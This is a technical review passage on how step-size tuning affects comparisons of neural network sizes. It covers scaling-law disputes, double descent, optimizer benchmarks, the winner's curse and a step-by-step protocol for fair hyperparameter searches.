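Transferring a step size from a small network to a large one is most trustworthy when the networks differ only in width and earlier tests covered the same architecture and optimizer. The small network should also train for as long as the large one, or the experimenter needs a tested correction for training length. Bahl and colleagues tuned the step size on a small network with their largest training budget and used the result, about 0.00027, for their full study. In short runs, the best step size was 0.001. With AdamW, long runs also need independent weight decay.

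The case for transferring the step size across network sizes is weaker for experiments like Neal and colleagues'. They measured test error after long training on few examples, while most evidence for transfer concerns training loss or large datasets. Their networks were also small enough to tune directly.

The best check is to train the largest network at the transferred step size and at values about three times lower and three times higher. Seo and colleagues measure failure by the transfer gap:

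transfer gap = |loss at the transferred step size − loss at the network's own best step size| / loss at its own best step size

Suppose the three losses are 2.52 at the lowest step size, 2.50 at the transferred one and 2.46 at the highest. The transfer gap is then at least 1.6%, and the experimenter should also try an even higher step size, since the highest one did best. Whether this gap matters depends on how much the loss varies between seeds. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.008 for the 300-million-parameter language model described in the first section, so a difference of 0.04 between two runs would be unlikely to arise by chance.

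If the transferred step size does best, the true best value probably lies within a factor of three of it. That may not be close enough, because in the earlier example with three widths, missing the best step size by about this much erased the wide network's advantage. A comparison that depends on small differences needs more closely spaced step sizes.

These runs should be full length and use the same measure as the final comparison, since transfer can fail late in training or hold only for training loss. Tests that need less compute can still catch some mistakes early. In *Tensor Programs V*, wider μP networks matched or beat narrower ones throughout training at the same settings, so a wide network that falls behind early suggests a faulty implementation. The coordinate check can fail even when transfer works, as the hybrid models show, so it cannot replace a direct comparison at the larger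 size.

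## Conclusions about network size that changed with tuning

Researchers have repeated several well-known comparisons after tuning settings that earlier experiments had kept the same for every network. Some conclusions changed and others did not, though tuning was rarely the only cause of a change. Many of these experiments trained language models with AdamW instead of SGD, and most changed other settings along with the step size.

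### How large a language model should be

A developer with a fixed amount of computation can use it to train a larger model or to train on more text. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND operations. If the best model size grows as C to the power a, the best amount of text grows as C to the power 1 − a.

Kaplan and colleagues (2020) estimated the exponent a at 0.88. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) estimated it at 0.5, and their result became known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model they trained to test it. With 100 times as much computation, the best model under Kaplan's law is about 58 times larger and needs only 1.7 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla law, model size and the amount of text both grow tenfold. Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3, but Chinchilla outperformed larger models trained with a similar amount of computation.

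Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, looked for the cause of the disagreement. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two text datasets, starting with settings close to Kaplan's and correcting them step by step. Each row below keeps the corrections above it, except that the last row drops the decay in step size.

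| Set-up | Exponent a, OpenWebText2 | Exponent a, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Output layer's computation counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorter warm-up for smaller models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Step-size decay matched to each run's length | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Step size, batch size and β₂ set for each model size | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The first correction changes only how computation is counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the output layer, which accounts for about 10% of the total in the larger models but about 90% in the smallest.

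The second correction concerns the step-size warm-up, which lasted 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model in Kaplan's experiments. At small budgets, the warm-up was at least about as long as the best run should have been. Models had to train on extra text to get through it, which left less computation for size. The best models at small budgets therefore came out too small, and the best size seemed to grow too fast with budget. The shared batch of about 524,000 tokens also hurt small models, which made only a few hundred updates.

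The last correction is the closest to a tuned-step comparison. Porian and colleagues searched over step size, batch size and β₂, which sets how long Adam's average of squared gradients lasts, for models of up to 108 million parameters and extrapolated to larger ones. These runs had no step-size decay, so they should be compared with the warm-up row. Relative to that row, tuning lowers the exponent by 0.085 on one dataset and 0.105 on the other, or 25% and 31% of the whole change. When they applied the tuned settings to RefinedWeb without the first two corrections, the exponent fell from 0.835 to 0.717, which is 35% of the whole change. Tuning explains roughly a quarter to a third of the disagreement, whether it is applied first or last. The experiment does not separate the effect of step size from those of batch size and β₂.

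Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected a different cause, that Kaplan's group did not match the decay in step size to the length of each run. However, matching it lowered the exponent by only about 0.03. Decay reduced the loss, especially at larger budgets, but hardly changed which model size was best.

A shorter warm-up lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats per token at small budgets, and so did tuning, but both made very little difference at large budgets. (A nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural.) The small models' loss had been higher because they were trained with settings that suited large models.

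One weakness is that the search trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the Chinchilla law favours. Porian and colleagues doubt that this biased the result. The original settings already suited longer runs, which had enough updates, so tuning could improve those runs less. The tuned settings also gave a similar exponent on OpenWebText2, although the search had used only RefinedWeb.

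### When fixed step sizes give the same scaling law

Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, tested the effect of the step size alone. They trained models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters at several step sizes and fitted scaling laws to different selections of the runs. One law used the best step size for each combination of model size and data. Others used a single step size, either 0.001 (best for the largest models), 0.002, or 0.004 (best for the smallest).

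The fitted laws differed greatly. But when Li and colleagues pooled the runs at all step sizes, they got nearly the same law as from the best runs alone, possibly because the poor runs raised the average loss by a similar amount at every network size, which would leave the comparison between sizes unchanged. The fixed step size of 0.004 gave the closest match to the Chinchilla law, closer than tuning did, so agreement with that law is not good evidence that an experimenter tuned well.

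Decisions made after training also changed the results. Removing the largest models from the fit greatly shifted the predicted ratio of data to model size, and the starting values of the curve-fitting procedure mattered too. Of the 51 scaling papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 40 described how the models were trained and 19 provided analysis code, so for many published laws nobody can check how much tuning mattered.

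Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, tested whether the Chinchilla law depends on how parameters are counted. They found that the original paper's parameter counts can be interpreted in three ways, which differ by up to 15.2%, but the choice made no meaningful difference to the law. When they distorted the counts on purpose, additive or systematic errors mattered most, because these could make the best ratio of tokens to parameters drift with model size. Kaplan's omission of the output layer was an error of this kind, since it affected small models far more than large ones.

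### Double descent as models grow

In double descent, test error typically peaks where a model is just large enough to fit its training data, then falls again as the model grows. Liu and Flanigan found in *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2023) that the peak can shrink or disappear if the step size is small.

Most of their experiments used random feature models, which have one hidden layer with fixed random weights and trainable output weights. The peak occurs when the number of features P equals the number of training examples N. At this size, the loss is also much flatter in some directions than in others, so training is slowest where the fully trained model would be worst.

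An example with invented numbers shows how this can hide the peak. After T updates with step size η, gradient descent covers a fraction f = 1 − (1 − ηλ)^T of the distance to the minimum in a direction with curvature λ. In linear regression, noise in the training answers adds error proportional to f²/λ. Suppose the flattest direction has a curvature of 0.0001 when P = N and 0.1 in a much larger model.

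| Training | Error from noise, P = N | Error from noise, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Step size 0.01, 10,000 updates | 1 | 10 |
| Step size 0.1, 10,000 updates | 91 | 10 |
| Step size 0.01, 100,000 updates | 91 | 10 |
| Fully converged | 10,000 | 10 |

The small step size hides the peak because the model with P = N has barely begun to fit the noise in its flattest direction. Training for ten times as long has the same effect as making the step size ten times larger.

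Liu and Flanigan's results on MNIST follow this pattern. Small step sizes, rapid decay and large batches all reduced or removed the peak, but it came back when they trained for 10,000 epochs instead of 1,000. With the longer training, the error curves for a small step size and for a large batch exactly matched the original curves for a step size of 0.01 and a batch size of 32. Experiments with two-layer neural networks gave consistent results.

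Lowering the step size mostly affected test error at the peak. It hardly changed the test error of models with more than three times as many features as training examples, so the good performance of very large models did not depend on the choice of step size.

Liu and Flanigan compared several shared step sizes but did not search for the best one at each model size. A validation search should avoid the settings that produce the double descent peak, since they raise the error, so a tuned comparison would probably show a smaller peak or none. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* also argues that double descent is not expected under common practices such as early stopping. The peak still occurs in fully trained models, so whether to include it in a comparison depends on whether the experimenter is studying full convergence or ordinary practice.

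The noise in the calculation above is not essential. In *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, Kuzborskij, Szepesvári and colleagues (2021) derived an upper limit on the error of linear regression trained by gradient descent. The limit depends on the smallest non-zero curvature. They found that quantities related to optimization explain double descent entirely when the training answers contain no noise.

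A small step size can also hide the second fall in error instead of the peak. *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* reports a regression experiment in which wide networks trained at a step size of 0.001 fitted their training data perfectly but had very large test errors. Extending the run from 4,000 epochs to 40,000 and then 100,000 reduced the test error only slowly. A step size of 0.01 gave low test errors after 4,000 epochs, and the usual double-descent curve reappeared. An experimenter who used only 0.001 would have concluded that very wide networks generalize badly.

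### Double descent during training

Test error can also fall, rise and fall again as a single network trains. In *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, Heckel and Yilmaz (2020) removed this pattern by giving different layers different step sizes.

They explain it with a linear model in which each input feature contributes its own U-shaped error curve. Let λ be the variance of the feature, a the strength of its signal and b the noise variance divided by the number of examples. After t updates with step size η, the feature contributes

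a·q² + b·(1 − q)², where q = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ

The first term is bias, which falls as the model learns the signal, and the second is variance, which rises as the model learns the noise. Their sum is lowest when q = b/(a + b), and a feature with a smaller ηλ takes longer to reach this value.

In their example, two features have equally strong signals but variances of 1 and 0.0225. At a shared step size of 0.05, the second feature takes about 45 times as many updates to reach its best point. The total error falls as the model learns the first feature, rises as it overfits that feature, and falls again as it learns the second. Raising the second feature's step size to about 2.2 makes both features reach their best points at the same time. The total error then falls only once, and its minimum is lower.

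In this model, tuning a single shared step size per network would leave the hump in place. When η is small, q depends almost entirely on the product ηt, so halving the step size only stretches the same curve over twice as many updates.

Heckel and Yilmaz then tested two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the training labels replaced at random. Without the random labels, neither network shows double descent. In a five-layer network, the final layer learned faster than the convolutional layers, and giving it a smaller step size removed the double descent and improved the best test error during training. In ResNet-18, using a smaller step size for the later half of the layers also removed the double descent. They had no theory for these two networks.

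This is a risk for comparisons of network size that stop every run after the same number of epochs. Even if each network uses its best single step size, one may be near the top of its hump while another is already past the top of its own.

### Rankings of architectures

Neural architecture search is the automated design of networks. Researchers often test search methods on NAS-Bench-201, a public database with the accuracies of 15,625 small convolutional architectures. The database compares them all at the same step size and with the same rule for starting weights, because tuning each architecture would have taken too much computation.

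Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Architecture-aware Scaling of Hyperparameters*, retrained a random sample of these architectures with a step size calculated for each. For a convolutional network whose signal can take several paths from input to output, they derived this rule from μP:

step size ∝ 1 / (q · √(sum of L³ over all paths))

where L is the depth of a path and q is the width of the convolutional filters. For a simple chain of layers, this reduces to the −3/2 rule for depth. Adding a one-layer shortcut to a four-layer chain barely changes the step size, because the deepest path dominates the sum. They also made the starting weights smaller in layers that receive more connections.

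Average test accuracy rose by 0.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 1.24 on CIFAR-100 and 2.09 on a reduced version of ImageNet, the benchmark's three datasets. The differences between architectures shrank, so the shared settings had hurt some architectures more than others. The rankings also changed, most of all among the best networks.

The change in ranking among the best architectures is weaker evidence than it looks, because their accuracies are so similar that random variation between runs can reorder them even with the same settings. Chen and colleagues also changed the starting weights along with the step sizes and trained every network until it converged, so the step size may explain only part of the improvement.

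The calculated step sizes are not fully tuned either. In separate tests, they correlated with the best values from a grid search at about 0.84 in fully connected networks and 0.86 in convolutional ones, so the rule accounts for roughly 70% of the variation in the best step size. The best step size in those searches was also the one with the lowest training loss after one epoch, not the highest final accuracy. A full search for each architecture could change the rankings again.

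### Claims about faster optimizers

Developers of new optimizers often claim that their methods train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten alternatives with AdamW on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that many earlier studies had used a poorly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied recipe for a model with about 100 million parameters, tuning the step size alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer that was twice as fast as this recipe might therefore be no faster than AdamW with a well-tuned step size.

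Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately for models of up to 520 million parameters. They changed one setting at a time and kept each change that lowered the final loss by more than 0.003. For the largest models, they extrapolated the best settings from the smaller ones. They defined the speedup as the amount of text AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer needs.

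No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The fastest were Muon, Soap and others that work on whole weight matrices. After tuning, they kept their advantage in the smaller models but were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. A fitted scaling law put Muon slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Using the same settings for different optimizers would have been unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion, an optimizer that stores less information than AdamW, and about 0.1 for AdamW. Small tuning errors sometimes reversed the ranking of two optimizers. The ranking could also change late in training as the step size decayed, so comparisons of unfinished runs were unreliable.

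By contrast, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that Muon, Soap and Shampoo, a related optimizer, were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at every size. They tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million parameters and used scaling rules to set the step size and weight decay for models with up to 1.4 billion. The step size followed μP, and the weight decay fell in proportion to 1/width. When they instead kept both constant, the advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew.

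The two groups used the same model widths and depths, so the falling advantage that Wen and colleagues found may itself come from imperfect tuning of the new optimizers. Wen and colleagues checked their extrapolated settings with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW. They also adjusted only the step size with scale for Muon, while for AdamW they adjusted weight decay as well. Qiu and colleagues found that Muon needs both adjustments. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, its speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1, close to what Wen and colleagues had measured.

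Qiu and colleagues also tested their own settings on the larger models, and doubling or halving the step size or weight decay never improved the loss for any of the four optimizers. This makes their result the more convincing of the two for these model sizes, although the groups also used different text and batch sizes. Careful tuning is necessary because loss falls so slowly as computation increases that, by their estimate, a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in computation.

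Another large comparison, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), tuned settings on models with 124 million and 210 million parameters and extrapolated them to models with 583 million and 720 million. According to Wen and colleagues, it ranked Mars, a variant of AdamW with less noisy updates, above Muon, the opposite of their own finding. They attribute the difference mainly to its smaller batches, which favour optimizers that reduce noise. For the larger models, they also point to its step sizes of 0.001 to 0.002, because 0.004 to 0.008 usually worked best in their own searches at 520 million parameters.

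Muon also outperformed AdamW in another experiment with tuned step sizes. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports a step-size search for each optimizer at each model size and amount of data. In models with 60 million parameters, Muon reached a loss 0.03 to 0.20 nats lower than AdamW. Muon has a second step size for the weights it leaves to AdamW, and changing it altered the loss by at most 0.021 nats.

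### An advantage that shrank or grew with size

Tuning can also reverse a trend across model sizes. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) studied a variant of Muon that weakens the weight decay as the step size falls during training. Earlier comparisons with ordinary Muon had usually given both methods the same step size and weight decay. Xin repeated the comparison at three model sizes, first with shared settings and then after tuning the product of step size and weight decay for each method. The table gives the variant's advantage in bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

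| Active parameters | Advantage, shared settings | Advantage, tuned settings | Share that survives tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% |

The variant's advantage over ordinary Muon seems to shrink as models grow when both use shared settings, but it is much smaller and increases with model size when the settings are tuned. The shared weight decay was too strong for both methods, but it hurt the variant less because the variant applies only about 73% as much decay over a run. The best amount of decay rose with model size and came closer to the shared value, so the shared setting hurt ordinary Muon less in larger models. This explains most of the apparent decline in the variant's advantage.

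There is stronger evidence that the variant has a small advantage than that the advantage grows with network size. At the smallest size, Xin also tuned the step size separately and trained four pairs of models at the best settings. The variant did better in all four pairs, by an average of 0.0026 bits per byte, which is equivalent to saving about 3% of the computation. The shared settings had suggested a 52% speedup.

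At the two larger sizes, Xin ran each setting only once, and some of the estimated best values lay outside the range Xin searched. The increase from 0.0036 to 0.0051 is only about twice the standard deviation Xin measured between seeds at the smallest size, so it could be due to chance.

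## How to tune each network fairly, and when a fixed step size is the better control

What a comparison of network sizes measures depends on how the experimenter sets the step size. Write E(n, η) for the average test error, over random seeds, of a network of size n trained with step size η. A fixed-step comparison at the value η₀ traces the curve

F(n) = E(n, η₀)

and a tuned-step comparison traces

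M(n) = the minimum of E(n, η) over all η

F(n) answers the question of how error changes with size for someone who always uses η₀. M(n) answers the question of how low SGD can bring the error at each size. The difference P(n) = F(n) − M(n) is the penalty for using η₀ at size n, and it is never negative. For two sizes,

F(n₂) − F(n₁) = [M(n₂) − M(n₁)] + [P(n₂) − P(n₁)]

Even if η₀ is a poor choice for both networks, the two comparisons therefore give the same difference unless using η₀ instead of a tuned step size worsens one network's result more than the other's.

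A real search finds only an approximate best value η̂, so a tuned-step experiment measures E(n, η̂), which is slightly above M(n).

### When a fixed step size is the better control

A fixed step size is the better control when the question is how networks train at that step size. Researchers had reported failures in very large transformers that did not appear in smaller ones with the same settings. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reproduced these failures in small models by raising the step size. In a model with 2.4 million parameters, for example, the outputs drifted to very negative values at a step size of 0.1. They also predicted that a larger model would become unstable at 0.01, by extrapolating the growth of signals inside the attention layers, and a training run confirmed it. Tuning the step size for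 each model would have hidden these effects, because tuning rules out step sizes at which training fails.

A fixed step size is also the better control for studying the edge of stability. To compare how soon the sharpness reaches 2/η at different widths, an experimenter has to keep the step size η the same, because changing η also changes the threshold.

A second use is to measure how much a badly chosen step size costs. Wortsman and colleagues define the sensitivity of a network to its step size as

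sensitivity = average over η of [min(final loss, starting loss) − best loss]

The sensitivity is the penalty P(n) averaged over a range of shared step sizes, with any run that diverges counted as having stayed at its starting loss. The experiments used seven step sizes from 0.0003 to 0.3. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting loss is 10, the best loss is 3, and six runs have penalties of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The seventh run diverges, so its penalty is 10 − 3 = 7. The sensitivity is then 8/7, or about 1.14, and seven eighths of it comes from the run that diverged.

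In these experiments, sensitivity to the step size rose with model size, and faster with depth than with width. A longer warm-up reduced it. μP kept the best step size stable as width grew but did not reduce the sensitivity, so a shared step size under μP still has to be chosen carefully.

A fixed-step comparison is also right for a user who cannot tune. Someone who always trains with a library's default step size of 0.001 needs to know E(n, 0.001). If a wide network does badly at that value, this user should choose a narrower one, however well the wide network could do with tuning. The result may not hold for users with a different default or parametrization.

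### A search, step by step

The steps below for a fair search combine advice from Google's tuning guide with methods from recent experiments.

1. Choose the measure and the training length before the search, and make the search runs as long as the final ones.
2. Space the step sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale, such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. An evenly spaced grid from 0 to 1 would put 90% of its values above 0.1. *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (2026) describes a search that starts with powers of ten to find the right scale, then tries about ten values around the best one until the chosen value beats both of its neighbours.
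3. If the best value lies at the edge of the grid, add values beyond that edge and repeat. There is one exception. If every larger step size diverges, the edge is the stability limit, and Google's guide suggests looking for a cause of the instability.
4. Train several seeds at each step size, or at least at those near the best.
5. Choose the step size on validation data.
6. Train new networks from scratch at the chosen step size, with new seeds, and report their test error.
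7. Plot the error against the step size for every network size, including the values that lost.

*Momentum as Residual-Driven Multiplier Correction for Deep Learning Optimization* (2026) describes steps 5 and 6 in practice. The experimenters searched with one seed, chose the step size by the average of the last three validation measurements, and retrained with five other seeds. Averaging three measurements makes it less likely that a step size is chosen because its run ended on an unusually good measurement.

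With several points on the curve, an experimenter can also fit a parabola to the error as a function of log η and read off its minimum. This uses all the runs near the best step size, not only the one with the lowest error. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, give evidence for the parabolic shape. They trained 1,024 networks with random settings on each of three tasks, one of which used a ResNet trained on ImageNet by SGD with momentum. Near the best settings, the results fitted a quadratic function plus normally distributed noise from the seeds. This region covered a third to a half of each search space, so a parabola can be trusted near the minimum but not across a very wide grid.

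The outcome can vary from one step-size search to the next, and retraining at the chosen step size does not measure this variation. Google's guide calls it study variance and notes that it can be larger or smaller than the variation between seeds. Repeating the whole search measures it directly and is practical for small networks like Neal and colleagues'.

### An example with a best value at the edge

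Suppose an experimenter compares a narrow network with a wide one and starts by trying four step sizes from 0.01 to 0.3. The table gives invented validation errors, each averaged over three seeds.

| Step size | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (added later) | 10.8% | 5.6% |
| 0.003 (added later) | 8.9% | 5.3% |
| 0.01 | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| 0.03 | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| 0.1 | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 6.6% | diverges |

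On the first grid, the narrow network does best at a step size of 0.1, with worse results on either side. The wide network does best at 0.01, the smallest value tried. An experimenter who stopped here would get errors of 6.0% and 5.9% and conclude that width makes almost no difference.

Because 0.01 is at the edge of the grid, the experimenter also tries step sizes of 0.003 and 0.001. The wide network's error falls to 5.3% at 0.003 and rises at 0.001, so its best step size is now inside the grid and its advantage is 0.7 percentage points. A parabola through each network's three lowest errors has its minimum within 0.02 percentage points of the lowest measured error, so a finer grid would hardly change the comparison.

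Five new runs of each network then give average test errors of 6.2% and 5.5%. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.2 points, the standard error of the difference is 0.2 × √(2/5), or about 0.13 points, so a difference of 0.7 points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The full table also contains every fixed-step comparison. At a shared step size of 0.1, the wide network's penalty is 2.5 points and the narrow network's is zero, so the wide network goes from 0.7 points better to 1.8 points worse. At 0.03 the networks are about equal, and at 0.01 the wide one is 1.5 points better. Readers can use the full table to check which conclusions depend on the step size. The complete experiment takes only 46 runs.

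### Why the winning run looks too good

An experimenter who trains many networks and reports the lowest validation error will usually report a number that is too low, because each result depends partly on luck and the lowest tends to be a lucky one. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) point out in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that it makes ordinary confidence intervals for the winner invalid.

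The effect is easy to calculate if all the step sizes are equally good and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. The table uses Jordan's σ of 0.15 percentage points for image classifiers.

| Runs compared | Expected error of the winner, relative to the truth | With σ = 0.15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16σ too low | 0.17 points |
| 10 | 1.54σ too low | 0.23 points |
| 50 | 2.25σ too low | 0.34 points |
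| 100 | 2.51σ too low | 0.38 points |

If one network gets 100 runs and another gets 10, the first gains a false advantage of about 0.15 points. Averaging three seeds at each step size reduces this advantage by a factor of √3.

Real step sizes are not all equally good, and this makes the bias smaller. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for choosing among K candidate changes to an AI system, which applies equally well to step sizes. On fresh selection data, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain by an average of

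(1 − h²) · s · κ

where s is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the multiplier for K candidates, such as 1.54 for ten. If the scores differ only by luck, h² is 0 and the full bias applies. If they differ only in quality, h² is 1 and there is no bias.

So the bias can differ between networks even when each gets the same number of runs. A network that performs about equally well at five step sizes has more chances of a lucky result than a network with only one good step size. With σ = 0.15, the first network would gain about 0.17 points from luck.

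Tuning step sizes on test data can bias a comparison even when every optimizer gets the same tuning, because the bias may not be equal for all of them. *Low-Order Explicit Hessian Imitation Method for Large-Scale Supervised Machine Learning* (2026) compares optimizers using the step sizes that did best on the test set for MNIST, CIFAR and some other datasets. It acknowledges that the absolute results may be too good, but offers a common defence, that the relative improvements remain valid because every optimizer was tuned the same way.

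The bias also appears in practice. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared the scores of tuned language-model set-ups with reference values from repeated simulation. The winning set-up's own score was too optimistic on average in all four combinations of task and tuning method.

New runs on test data remove this bias from the reported error, but the search may still have chosen a slightly wrong step size. Near the minimum, this usually raises the error only a little. If new runs would take too much compute, Zrnic and Fithian's correction gives a valid interval for the error at the chosen step size from the existing results.

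### Equal numbers of trials are not equal tuning

Even when every network gets the same number of tuning trials, the ranking can depend on that number. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a convolutional network on classifying the sentiment of film reviews. They calculated the expected best validation accuracy for each smaller number of trials. Logistic regression was ahead for up to about 10 trials, after which the convolutional network led. The convolutional network's best run reached 40.5%, compared with 39.8% for logistic regression.

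Trials also differ in computing time. One run took about 39 seconds for the convolutional network and 1.6 seconds for logistic regression, so logistic regression would stay ahead for longer if the budget were measured in computing time rather than in trials. Dodge and colleagues conclude that there may be no simple way to make such a comparison fair, and recommend plotting the expected best result against the budget.

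Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, showed that Dodge and colleagues' estimate of this curve is too low on average. Suppose three trials score 60, 70 and 80, and we want the expected best score from two trials. Dodge and colleagues' formula can count the same trial twice, which gives 74.4. Tang and colleagues average the best score over the three pairs of different trials, which gives 76.7.

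The difference can reverse a ranking. In one of Tang and colleagues' simulations, the original formula wrongly ranked a simple network above a recurrent one that was harder to tune but better after enough trials. They also found that 95% bootstrap confidence intervals, computed by resampling the trials, contained the true value only about 70% of the time. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) provides intervals with exact coverage for the median best result.

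The main danger in comparing network sizes is that one size may be harder to tune than another. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with many random combinations of settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters.

At these percentages, 10 random trials give the small model a 1 − (1 − 0.079)¹⁰, or 56%, chance of finding at least one such combination, and the large model a 96% chance. Reaching a 95% chance takes 37 trials for the small model but only 10 for the large one. Giving both models the same number of trials would therefore tend to exaggerate the benefit of size.

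Small models take little compute to train, so running many trials on them is practical. If the amount of text grows in proportion to the model, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. Lourie and colleagues found no visible scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings per size, and an accurate one when they tried 256. Giving the smaller networks more trials increases the winner's curse for them, which is another reason to report results from new runs.

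Lourie and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Wortsman and colleagues' finding that larger models are more sensitive to the step size, but the two groups measured different things. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the penalty over a range that included very high step sizes, where a single failure can dominate the average. Lourie and colleagues counted how many combinations of several settings were nearly as good as the best. They also trained larger models on more text and found that both changes together made tuning easier, whereas Wortsman and colleagues trained every size for the same number of updates. An experimenter should therefore measure sensitivity for the networks under study rather than assume that it rises or falls with size.

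### Settings that interact with the step size

Tuning only the step size can still favour some networks if the other settings suit them better than the rest. The clearest evidence comes from comparisons of optimizers. In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) repeated a 2017 experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which SGD did better on CIFAR-10 than Adam and RMSProp, another optimizer that adjusts the step for each weight. They got the same result with the original search, which covered only the initial step size. When they also tuned momentum and epsilon, all four optimizers in the experiment had nearly the same test error.

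Choi and colleagues then reversed part of a ranking by Schneider and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, Adam did worse than SGD with momentum when they tuned only the step size, but better when they tuned all the optimizers' settings. They conclude that the search space may be the single most important reason for the rankings in such studies.

Their comparison had a useful check that comparisons across network sizes lack. SGD with momentum becomes plain SGD when the momentum is zero, so after a complete search it cannot do worse than plain SGD. If it does worse, the search has failed. A wide network can represent any function that a narrower one can, but no choice of step size makes it follow the narrow network's path during training. If a wide network does worse, the cause may therefore be a poor search or a real effect of width.

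Batch size is the most obvious setting to check. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports a joint search over step size and batch size for language models with 50 million to 400 million parameters, with three seeds per combination. In the fitted rules, a tenfold increase in parameters roughly halves the best step size and multiplies the best batch size by about six. If every model used the smallest model's best batch size, the larger models might perform below their best even with a tuned step size. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also reports that, at small batch sizes, the best step size fell as model size increased.

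The best weight decay can change along with the batch size and step size. *Seesaw* (2025) searched over step sizes and weight decays for a model with 150 million parameters. The best step size was 0.003 and the best weight decay was 0.0001 at batch sizes of 128 and 256, but they rose to 0.01 and 0.001 at a batch size of 512.

With a good choice of coordinates, a coarse grid search wastes fewer runs on poor combinations of settings. Xin searched over the step size and its product with weight decay, because good combinations of step size and weight decay lie along a narrow diagonal when the two are plotted against each other. Choi and colleagues similarly tuned Adam by searching over epsilon and the ratio of step size to epsilon.

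Wide search ranges can also make good settings harder to find. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) compared search spaces for the same optimizers and found that the choice made a large difference. Two versions of SGD with momentum needed much wider ranges than optimizers related to Adam to cover all the values that had worked on different tasks. Those ranges also contained many bad combinations, so random trials found good ones less often. The same could happen if one search range must cover the best step sizes of both very narrow and very wide networks.

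A step size search can also give misleading results when regularization is missing. Google's guide warns that anything that makes training worse can reduce overfitting, including a step size that is too small. If a wide network overfits more than a narrow one, a very small step size may give the wide network its lowest validation error only because it leaves training unfinished. The guide recommends adding or retuning regularization when the best runs overfit badly. Neal and colleagues left regularization out on purpose, so they could not have done this without changing their question.

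An experimenter who cannot tune everything can at least test the settings most likely to interact with size. For example, they can change the momentum or batch size for the smallest and largest networks, then retune the step size for each. If the difference between the two networks stays about the same, the original momentum or batch size probably did not cause it.

### Training length and very large networks

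Because the best step size depends on the length of training, a ranking of sizes may hold only for one length. Theory gives a simple rule for an idealized case. If the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, and its gradients are never larger than G, the best constant step size for K updates is

η = D / (G√K)

where D is the distance from the starting weights to the solution. Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025), in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, use this formula to explain methods that set the step size automatically. A run four times as long needs half the step size.

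Language-model researchers use similar corrections. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) scales the peak step size by 1/√T for a training length T, whatever the model size. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) describes a gentler correction, which multiplies the step size by 0.7 when training is three times as long. The 1/√T rule would multiply it by 0.58.

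Neal and colleagues' final runs were ten times as long as their searches, so these corrections would put the best step size for the final runs between a third and a half of the value they used. Both corrections come from settings very different from theirs, so only a search at the full run length would show which step size is best.

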